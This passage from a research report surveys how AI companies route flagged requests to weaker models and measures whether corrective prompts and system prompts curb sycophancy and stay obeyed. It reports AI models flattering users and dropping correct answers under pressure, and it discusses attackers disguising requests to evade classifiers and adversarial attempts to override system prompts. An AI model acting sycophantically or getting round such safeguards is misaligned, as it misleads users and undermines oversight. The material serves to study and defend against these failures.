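OpenAI's release notes record no further change to the safety router between October 2025 and the end of May 2026, and the company did not announce that it had switched the router off. But the router became less important once OpenAI had improved the default model's training and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

In May 2026, OpenAI described a different approach in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It had trained ChatGPT to notice danger that becomes clear only gradually. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern arises. These summaries give the answering model information it would otherwise lack, rather than changing which model answers. This could help when an ordinary-looking question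 follows a despairing message, even in a new chat.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these gains are in percentage points. Its graders scored the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so the summaries sometimes contained mistakes. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with the summaries and answers without them.

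### OpenAI's treatment of cybersecurity requests

In February 2026, OpenAI also began routing suspected hacking requests to a less capable model. Its page *Cyber Safety* says that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. If classifiers detected suspicious activity, GPT-5.2 answered instead.

This does the opposite of the distress router, which was supposed to send people to a better model. If the classifier wrongly flags a programmer, they get a weaker model, and a real attacker has good reason to disguise a request so the classifier misses it.

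Lack of notice was again a problem. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a customer reported noticing on February 12 that Codex had become slower and felt different, then turning on logging and finding that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI initially showed notices only in a test version of Codex's command-line program and promised to add them elsewhere within days. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) found dozens of reported false positives. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user gained approval through its Trusted Access program or the restriction expired.

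OpenAI then moved away from automatic switching. With GPT-5.6, it held some cybersecurity and biology requests for an additional check. Users could choose to retry with Luna, a faster but weaker version of the model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not "silently switch models". A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry option. After the check, the user gets either the answer or a notice that ChatGPT can't show it.

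OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar measures for GPT-6 Astra. Checks may slow, pause or stop work, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky have a wider range of requests refused. OpenAI also built more of the protection into the model's weights. When it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

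### Anthropic's fallback to weaker models

Anthropic went further with routing when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. By late 2026, Anthropic had changed which models received these requests, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explain.

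| Selected model | What the classifier flags | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Biology with possible harmful uses, or some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Opus 5.5 | The same biology and language-model topics | Opus 5 answers |
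| Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Any of these | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

When Anthropic's apps switch a conversation to a weaker model, they show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT's router could switch back immediately. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the chat until they edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves. In the API, Anthropic blocks the flagged request, and another model answers only if the developer has set up a fallback.

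Anthropic initially hid one safeguard, which covered requests about building advanced language models, but later reversed that decision. Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it would have needed more time to make a visible safeguard robust, because users can probe one to find its limits, but concluded that keeping it hidden had been "the wrong tradeoff".

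At launch, Anthropic said its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all questions from biologists. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data and retraining it. In August, this cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't say how many it misses. A broad classifier lets a company release a model sooner, but making the classifier precise takes further training, as repairing the model itself would.

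Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as expected if the classifier was catching the relevant tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

The fallback also affects legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the classifiers diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The two sets of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap does not precisely measure the effect of switching models.

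Mowshowitz thinks this drawback is acceptable, because without the fallback the public would have had to use Opus for everything. His argument works for a provider deciding whether to release a powerful new model, but it applies less well to the ChatGPT users who lost access to a model they were already using.

There is no public sign that Google reroutes flagged requests in this way. In July 2026, Popa and Flynn (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model Google trained specifically for security work. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google limited it to selected partners. Google therefore restricts who can use the model, rather than using a classifier to decide which of the public's messages to send to it.

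## Experiments on what corrective instructions fix and what they cost

No company in the incidents above has published how much a corrective prompt reduced the fault it targeted. Outside researchers have measured this on other models by running the same tests with and without an instruction. In the recent tests, prompts work better than the critics of OpenAI's April 2025 patch expected, but they often introduce a new fault.

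### How FIGS tests a conversation

In the most direct test on current models, *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues ran eight models through 500 scenarios under different system prompts. A second language model played the user for five messages, adapting to the replies. It could repeat a request, mention its seniority, or describe anxiety about a performance review. A third model then gave the whole conversation two scores, each from 1 (a pass) to 4.

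The first score measures sycophancy, such as dropping a sound position under pressure or praising the user more than the evidence supports. The second measures what the researchers call calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what the user has shared, describing it accurately and leaving personal decisions to them. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy and 110 target acknowledgment.

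In the paper's running example, a frustrated team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint. A model fails on sycophancy if it agrees that the delay was deliberate, and on acknowledgment if it correctly says there is no proof of intent but ignores the team lead's frustration.

The baseline system prompt describes a warm "AI friend" and warns against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", the phrase OpenAI used in its April 2025 patch. The "factual" prompt, about 1,560 words long, requires the model to hold its position under social pressure and change it only for new evidence. It sets a neutral tone and lets the model note a feeling the user reports, but "nothing more".

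| Model | Sycophancy failures, baseline to factual prompt | Acknowledgment failures, baseline to factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% to 7.4% | 5.5% to 41.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% to 22.3% | 4.5% to 9.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% to 16.2% | 5.5% to 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% to 7.2% | 0.9% to 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% to 7.3% | 1.8% to 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% to 7.4% | 5.5% to 10.0% |
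| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% to 3.1% | 0.9% to 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% to 0.8% | 26.4% to 40.0% |

These results suggest that prompt patches can reduce habits that are in the weights. With each model's weights unchanged, sycophancy failures fell by 24 to 57 points, and 93% of the remaining failures got the mildest failing score. The prompt also worked under sustained pressure, at least for five replies. With the baseline prompt, only 6% of the sycophancy failures appeared in the first reply.

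The baseline results are less encouraging for a one-line patch. Every model's prompt included the warning against flattery, yet the models still failed in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. But the prompt also asked for warmth, and nobody tested it without the warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

### What a sycophancy test alone would miss

Acknowledgment failures rose for all eight models. The increase was statistically significant for five models on the 110 acknowledgment scenarios, and for seven when the judge scored all 500 conversations. These failures were more serious than the remaining sycophancy, since about half scored 3 or 4. Pulipaka and colleagues call this the "paternalism trap", in which the model sticks to the facts but becomes cold or dismissive.

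The patch cut Gemini's flattery failure rate from 64.4% to 7.4%, but in the same 390 scenarios its acknowledgment failures rose from 3.1% to 30.5%. A provider responding to a scandal over flattery would naturally test for flattery, so it would probably learn from its users that the model had become cold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Anthropic's first evaluations similarly missed the 3% loss in coding performance from its length limit for Claude Code.

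The factual prompt may still be worth using. Across all eight models and 500 scenarios, the share of conversations that failed on at least one of the two scores fell from 50.0% with the baseline prompt to 27.5% with the factual prompt. If the two faults are equally bad, that is a large improvement. But a cold reply matters much more to someone describing a bereavement than to someone checking a spreadsheet, so the same patch could be good for one product and bad for another.

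The side effects also depend on the model. Across all 500 conversations, Kimi K3's rate of acknowledgment failures hardly changed (5.2% to 5.4%), while Gemini's rose from 3.6% to 33.0%.

### Prompts that also ask for warmth

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third prompt, which they call "optimal", and tried it on four models. It keeps the factual prompt's rules about evidence and pressure but replaces the neutral tone with proportionate warmth. It also instructs the model to recognize feelings without endorsing the user's account of other people's motives.

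| Model | Sycophancy failures in sycophancy scenarios, baseline to optimal prompt | Acknowledgment failures in acknowledgment scenarios, baseline to optimal prompt | Sycophancy failures in acknowledgment scenarios, baseline to optimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% to 24.9% | 5.5% to 0.9% | 65.5% to 47.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% to 28.2% | 5.5% to 0.9% | 50.0% to 47.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% to 18.7% | 5.5% to 1.8% | 37.3% to 34.5% |
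| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% to 8.2% | 0.9% to 0.0% | 14.5% to 14.5% |

The first two columns of results suggest that a provider can avoid most of the tradeoff by writing the prompt carefully. But Pulipaka and colleagues caution that they tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and that its sections closely match those rules. They offer it as a reference point and do not recommend it as a fix.

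In conversations designed around the user's feelings (last column), the optimal prompt barely reduced sycophancy for three of the four models. The factual prompt did reduce it, to 16.4% for Gemini and 5.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the tradeoff therefore remains in emotional conversations, where GPT-4o's flattery worried people most.

An emergency patch would probably be much shorter than either prompt. On a subset of 200 scenarios and four models, a 60-word prompt cut sycophancy failures by 24 to 51 points. Acknowledgment failures rose from 6% to 40% for Gemini, 1% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% to 50% for Grok. DeepSeek's rise from 6% to 13% could be due to chance. A 164-word prompt that explicitly allowed warmth did less damage, but Gemini still failed 32% of the acknowledgment scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. Both short prompts replaced the whole baseline prompt and asked for brief replies,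 so the brevity of the replies may have caused some of the coldness.

### Refusing valid corrections

A model that has learned to resist users may also resist them when they are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this on four small open models. After the model answered a question, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. They then calculated two rates:

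- yielding rate = correct answers the model abandons under pressure / answers that were correct at first
- updating rate = wrong answers the model corrects when given evidence / answers that were wrong at first

A good remedy lowers the yielding rate without lowering the updating rate. The experiment tested three remedies, none of which was a prompt. Two were forms of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses only the better ones. The third, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and, like a prompt, leaves the weights unchanged.

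Training models with DPO to resist pressure lowered the yielding rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at updating in response to evidence, by at least one of two measures. Llama 3.1 had the largest loss, on a fact-checking dataset. Its yielding rate fell by 32.9 points, but its updating rate fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as their own claim. But on questions about obscure people and places, the same kind of training cut Llama's yielding rate by 41.9 points and improved its updating. Ma and colleagues also trained the models to resist pressure and update on evidence together, but a tradeoff remained in seven of the 16 combinations.

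The neurons most involved in yielding to pressure overlapped heavily with those most involved in accepting evidence, and the two behaviors shifted the model's activations in similar directions. Pushing the model away from one may therefore push it away from the other. However, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured 67 behaviors in three models, found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the side effects, so shared directions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

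It is less clear whether a corrective prompt does the same damage. FIGS includes 55 scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence, and the judge never recorded a failure to update under the baseline or factual prompt. But the judge can report a broken rule only in conversations where it has already found unsupported claims in the user's favor, so a model that rejected good evidence might pass.

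### Comparing prompts with training

Few experiments have tried prompts and retraining on the same fault, and the two most useful used small models. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) put false information into questions and checked whether models still answered correctly. They also tested for over-correction by having an unsure user suggest the right answer after the model had answered incorrectly. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 56.7% of the questions correctly without the false information.

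| Remedy | Kind | Correct despite the user's error | Accepts a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.5% | Not reported |
| "Let's think step by step" | Prompt | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Examples of disagreeing with wrong users | Fine-tuning | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | Reinforcement learning | 50.3% | 79.6% |

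The prompt did not help against sycophancy. The model accepted most valid corrections, but it also agreed with most errors. Fine-tuning nearly doubled its accuracy but made it reject more than half of the valid corrections. SMART, which rewards each reasoning step for making the model more certain of the right answer, did well on both tests. Retraining can therefore fix a fault more thoroughly than a prompt, but simple retraining can over-correct, as a prompt can.

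This was a weak test of prompt patches because the step-by-step prompt did not mention sycophancy. Another prompt, warning that the question might contain incorrect information, did not help either (10.1%).

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares five prompting methods, including adding "Be critical.", with a training method called PlurPO on advice about personal conflicts. In PlurPO, the model being trained lists the other people affected, writes several replies and judges which ones each person would find unacceptable. Training then favors replies that everyone could accept. After PlurPO training, the model sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%.

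No prompt matched PlurPO across all four datasets, but on one of them PlurPO led to more people being wrongly blamed than the prompts did. PlurPO also had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on separate questions to match how often humans endorse a user's actions, whereas they took most of the prompts from earlier work and did not tune them this way.

A model trained to stay neutral took an explicit position in only 0.6% of its replies to users who stated an intention to do something harmful, compared with 15.7% for the original model, 51.1% for the original with "Be critical." added to its prompt, and 85.5% for the PlurPO model. By this measure, adding two words to the prompt worked better than training for neutrality. The neutral model also told a user who had cheated on his girlfriend that his feelings were valid.

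Training may also become faster. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their training examples with an 8-billion-parameter model, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same examples reduced its sycophancy. A provider could prepare such examples before an incident, though it would still have to train, test and release the new weights.

### Why similar instructions have different results

Corrective prompts may work better on current systems than on the small models used in these comparisons. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared several prompt fixes on three models and found that, for the more capable models, ordinary prompts did almost as well as choosing the best fix for each question. The weaker models improved less because they lacked the underlying knowledge.

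Wording matters too. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked models debatable yes-or-no questions and added a hint such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Their score is

*S* = log<sub>10</sub>(*P*(yes | hint toward yes) / *P*(yes | hint toward no)),

so a model with a score of 1 is ten times as likely to answer yes when the user leans that way. They told the models, "Do not be sycophantic", and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to contradict the user.

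A longer prompt worked better. It contained ten examples in which a model considers what it would have answered if the user had leaned the other way. With hints of medium certainty, Llama's score fell from 0.97 to 0.07, although Haiku still over-corrected. The improvement may come partly from extra reasoning, because the short instruction allowed only a one-word answer. The longer prompt uses more tokens on every request. Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence with this prompt, but they did not run that check on other models.

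General instructions can also fail because they don't address the cause of the fault. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tested 15 system prompts on a model whose training examples, meant as warnings, had taught it to produce insecure content. Telling the model to be secure, or to act as a security expert, had no effect. The prompt "Your training may be compromised" eliminated the insecure content. However, a provider would have to know about the training problem to write that prompt, and it might make the model refuse harmless requests.

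### Test conditions and real incidents

The FIGS results depend on a simulated user. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of the test with GPT-6 Astra instead of a weaker model as the user. Sycophancy rates hardly changed, but acknowledgment failures under the factual prompt rose from 17% to 42% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 63% for Gemini. The stronger simulator brought up painful feelings again in later messages, which gave the tested model more chances to ignore them. Real users may do the same, so the factual prompt could lead to more acknowledgment failures than the main results suggest.

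The judge is also a model. On one set of conversations, its sycophancy scores agreed with the human panel's better than the annotators agreed with one another (0.75 against 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). On a held-out set, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.63. Single verdicts are also unreliable. When the researchers ran the same sycophancy scenarios three times, only 49% to 62% of them, depending on the model, got the same verdict each time. Overall rates moved by only 3 to 5 points, so this noise cannot explain the large drops in sycophancy.

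The failure rates do not measure how often these models flatter people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made the benchmark difficult. They built two candidate scenarios for each slot and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one.

Pulipaka and colleagues wrote their prompts with a finished benchmark and time to revise, neither of which OpenAI had when it wrote its patch during an incident. They also tested ordinary released models, whereas the April 2025 version of GPT-4o had just gone through training that rewarded flattery. A prompt might be less effective against such a strong tendency, just as an instruction to refuse only partly restrained the small model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to accept harmful requests.

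Pulipaka and colleagues have published their scenarios, simulator and judge, so a provider could check a draft patch for flattery and coldness before releasing it. For a less familiar fault, the provider might have to build the test during the incident.

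## Experiments on whether system prompts keep being obeyed

Pulipaka and colleagues tested corrective prompts over five user messages. In a live product, a patch also has to work in much longer conversations, alongside many other instructions, and with users who may want the behavior it forbids. A patch is brittle if it stops working when these conditions change. Researchers have measured four kinds of failure:

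- Drift: the model obeys an instruction early in a conversation but not later.
- Conflict: a user asks for the opposite, and the model does what the user wants.
- Overload: the prompt holds so many instructions that the model drops some of them.
- Rewording: the model obeys when someone phrases a request one way but not another.

### Long conversations

A chatbot app normally sends the system prompt with every request, so the patch stays in the model's input, but it becomes a smaller part of that input as the chat grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift from the system prompt within eight rounds of conversation in a 2024 study. They suggested that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as other text accumulates.

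Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *SEQUOR*, with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 user messages each. They took instructions such as "All responses must be snarky" from real chats and left out those that models tend to follow unprompted. Another model judged every reply.

| Instructions | Average fall in compliance by message 50, 11 models | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
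|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, all given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row combines drift with overload, since the model starts with one instruction and ends with three. When the user replaced an instruction with a new one, compliance returned to its initial level but then usually fell faster than before.

Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, and several were small. Newer and larger models seem to drift less. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, they satisfied both the standing rule and the current request in 90.9% of replies at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the weakest, at 62.4% over the whole test. In a longer test, the other six obeyed 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn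 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The drop between turns 30 and 50 amounts to four replies out of 72, so it could easily be chance.

Zhu and Yuan also asked the model, in a separate copy of each failed conversation, to restate the rule. In 70 of 79 cases it could, which means it still had access to the rule but did not apply it. In the longer test, every failure on a numerical rule at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, which a ban on flattery would not require. Restating the active rule recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens.

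In both experiments, the rule came from the user. Models might obey a rule in the system prompt for longer, because companies train them to give system prompts priority, but neither experiment tested this.

### Users who ask for the opposite

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn to prioritize the system prompt in training, rather than being programmed to do so, and can therefore make mistakes.

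Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to obey the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models one instruction in the system prompt and an incompatible one from the user. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the experiment combined 100 tasks with six pairs of instructions and tested each pair both ways round, for 1,200 prompts in all. Swapping the instructions shows whether a model respects the system prompt or just prefers one of the two requests. The models strongly preferred certain instructions wherever they appeared, and did not reliably favor the system prompt even on simple formatting.

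Many newer models do much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran 499 such conflicts five times on each of 32 model configurations. The table shows how often some of these models followed the system prompt.

| Model | All conflicts | Direct requests, plain rule | Direct requests, firmer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
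| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

The firmer version added wording that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A provider can make this improvement in minutes. By contrast, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, IHEval, telling models which sources of instructions outranked others had helped little. The firmer wording may have worked better because the models were newer, or because the warning was attached to a particular rule.

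Compliance also varied with the kind of rule, averaging 93.8% for rules about permitted topics and attitudes, such as not disparaging a company, but only 53.2% for a ban on using any tools. A patch against flattery or slurs is more like the first group. However, each test had only one user message, and FIGS suggests that models find it harder to keep following a rule when a user keeps pressing.

### Training models to rank instructions

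Companies try to make system prompts more reliable by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, such as the Model Spec's order of system, developer and user messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which places the output of tools last. They define it as a set of acceptable replies that shrinks at each level. If *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the set of replies that the higher levels allow, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set that satisfies the next level's instruction, then

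*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if any reply satisfies both, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for a short answer, the model should give a short answer in English. If the user asks for French, the model should ignore that request.

The training uses reinforcement learning. Each exercise begins with a high-ranking instruction, such as including a certain word, and a small program that checks whether a reply obeys it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model disobey, and revises it after seeing what fails. The trained model answers the final version, and the program's score for that answer is the reward. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model can't score well by refusing everything.

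Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5 mini.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys system over user | 84% | 95% |
| Obeys developer over user | 83% | 95% |
| Obeys system over developer | 86% | 86% |
| Follows realistic system prompts | 82% | 89% |
| Withstands people deliberately trying to make it disobey | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

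The realistic prompts come from a test that Mu and colleagues built from 14 assistants that people had published online. Its 239 handwritten cases use no technical tricks, and in some of them the user wants nothing that the system prompt forbids. The trained model still failed about one in nine cases. Deliberate attempts to make it break the system prompt succeeded about as often, so a prompt patch will not reliably stop a determined person.

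The only ranking this training did not improve was that of system messages over developer messages, which could matter for API customers. If OpenAI used a system message to patch a fault in other companies' products, and a developer's prompt called for the opposite, the patch would depend on the model following the system message over the developer's.

Two other papers suggest why gaps remain. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two whole goals. Adding examples of such conflicts made two small open models follow the hierarchy better on realistic tasks. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the failures of reasoning models into three types: the model overlooks an instruction, misjudges which instruction has priority,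 or reaches the right decision in its reasoning but then writes a reply that contradicts it. The third type resembles what happened in Zhu and Yuan's test, where models could recite rules that they did not follow.

Hierarchy training changes the weights, so a provider has to complete it before an incident. It also teaches a model what to do when two instructions conflict, but many faults don't involve a conflict. GPT-5.5 brought up goblins without any user asking, so a better ranking of instructions might not have helped.

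### Prompts with many instructions

Mu and colleagues also tested overload by adding up to 20 rules to the prompt of a real adventure game. Each rule required certain text under certain conditions. GPT-4o, o3-mini and three other models of early 2025 followed a few rules fairly well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 testable rules on average, so this decline could already affect ordinary products.

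More recently, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models by asking them to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set features such as the word count and the closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. A program checked 160 essays per model at each number of rules. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
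|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, because more rules give the model more chances to fail. If a model obeys each rule with probability *p*, independently, it obeys all *N* rules with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules implies a *p* of about 99.4%. At that rate, 77% of its essays should have obeyed every rule with 40 rules, but only 23.8% did, which implies a *p* of about 96.5%. So the model also obeyed each rule less reliably as the list grew.

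Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, points out that adding instructions in tests of this kind also makes the task itself harder, since an essay that must include dozens of given words is difficult to write. He avoided this by having GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text, where each rule was independent of the others. The model could follow 37 or 38 replacement rules with 95% accuracy. GPT-4o mini is old and small, but the result confirms that the number of rules by itself affects accuracy.

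For a patch, the chance that the model ignores one particular line matters more than the chance that it breaks any rule. Kutomanov reviews a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that measured this more directly. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. With 150 to 200 instructions, models were noticeably more likely to miss those late in the list. A model may therefore be more likely to miss the newest patch if the provider keeps adding patches to the end of a long prompt.

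A separate reminder might help. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting rules 2–21% less often while also doing another task. Emphasizing the rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to 90–100%, but the reminder became unreliable when several rules applied at once.

### Reworded requests

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether small changes in a request cause a model to miss an instruction. They took 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and wrote nine variants of each. Three used different wording, three added another requirement, and three changed a detail, for example from 400 words to 450. They counted how often each of 46 models succeeded on all ten versions of a request.

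GPT-5 did best, succeeding on 95.9% of the original requests and on all ten versions of a request 78.4% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 61.6% of the originals and on all ten versions 27.9% of the time. When Dong and colleagues counted only the original and three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four 90.4% of the time.

These drops look worse than they are, since passing ten tests is always harder than passing one. If GPT-5's failures had been independent and every version equally hard, it would have passed all four wordings about 85% of the time and all ten versions about 66% of the time. It passed more often than that in both cases, so its failures were concentrated in certain requests, and most rephrasings made no difference.

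Dong and colleagues usually left the system prompt empty, so they did not test whether a user's wording can defeat a patch. McCauley and colleagues tested this with indirect requests, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt banned the word "example". Average compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% when users openly asked the model to break the rule and 83.1% when the request was indirect. Grok 4.20's compliance fell from 96.3% with open requests to 86.3% with indirect ones. Indirect requests are probably closer to how flattery arises, since someone who wants praise for a business plan is more likely to ask what the model thinks of it than to ask openly for praise.

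The wording of the system prompt also matters. In a simulated investment task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5 mini sometimes strayed from its assigned goal until the prompt explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including money tied up in stocks it already held. The added instruction had little effect on most other models.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports an automated search for requests that trigger odd habits Claude models picked up in training. With Anthropic's published system prompts in place, the search found fewer such habits and the models showed them much less often, but the prompts "do not solve these issues". These prompts are long and detailed, so a single added line would probably do less.

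### Instructions never to mention something

A prohibition has a particular difficulty, because it usually has to name the thing it bans. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He wrote 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and measured the probability *P*<sub>0</sub> that the model would give that answer. He then banned the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. The chance of a violation was roughly

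*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>2.95 − 2.76*P*<sub>0</sub></sup>).

The model used the banned word in 5% of answers when the word was unlikely to begin with (*P*<sub>0</sub> below 0.2), and in 44% when it was the natural answer (*P*<sub>0</sub> of at least 0.8). This is a problem for patches, because a provider bans a word when the model has a strong tendency to use it.

The ban had raised the banned word's probability for 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer still contained the word. More often, the ban had lowered the probability too little. OpenAI's goblin instruction could in principle have had either effect.

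Larger models are better at obeying bans on particular words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o obeyed a rule against certain keywords 95% of the time and a rule against commas every time. But these tests may not have banned the words the model was most likely to use, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks. For words that a model is very likely to use, Rana suggests also filtering the finished answer.

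### Rare failures in a large service

A patch can do well in all of these tests and still fail often in absolute terms. If a model breaks an instruction in a share *q* of its replies, and the failures are independent, the chance that it obeys the instruction in *n* replies in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Replies that break the instruction | Chance of 100 replies without a breach | Breaches in a billion replies |
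|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 99% | 100,000 |

The middle column assumes that breaches in different replies are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for the router's errors. If the model breaks the instruction in every reply of 1% of conversations and never in the rest, 99% of conversations have no breach. Real failures probably fall between independence and this extreme clustering, since GPT-5's were concentrated in certain requests. The last column doesn't require independence, but clustering determines whether millions of people see one bad reply each or a much smaller group sees many.

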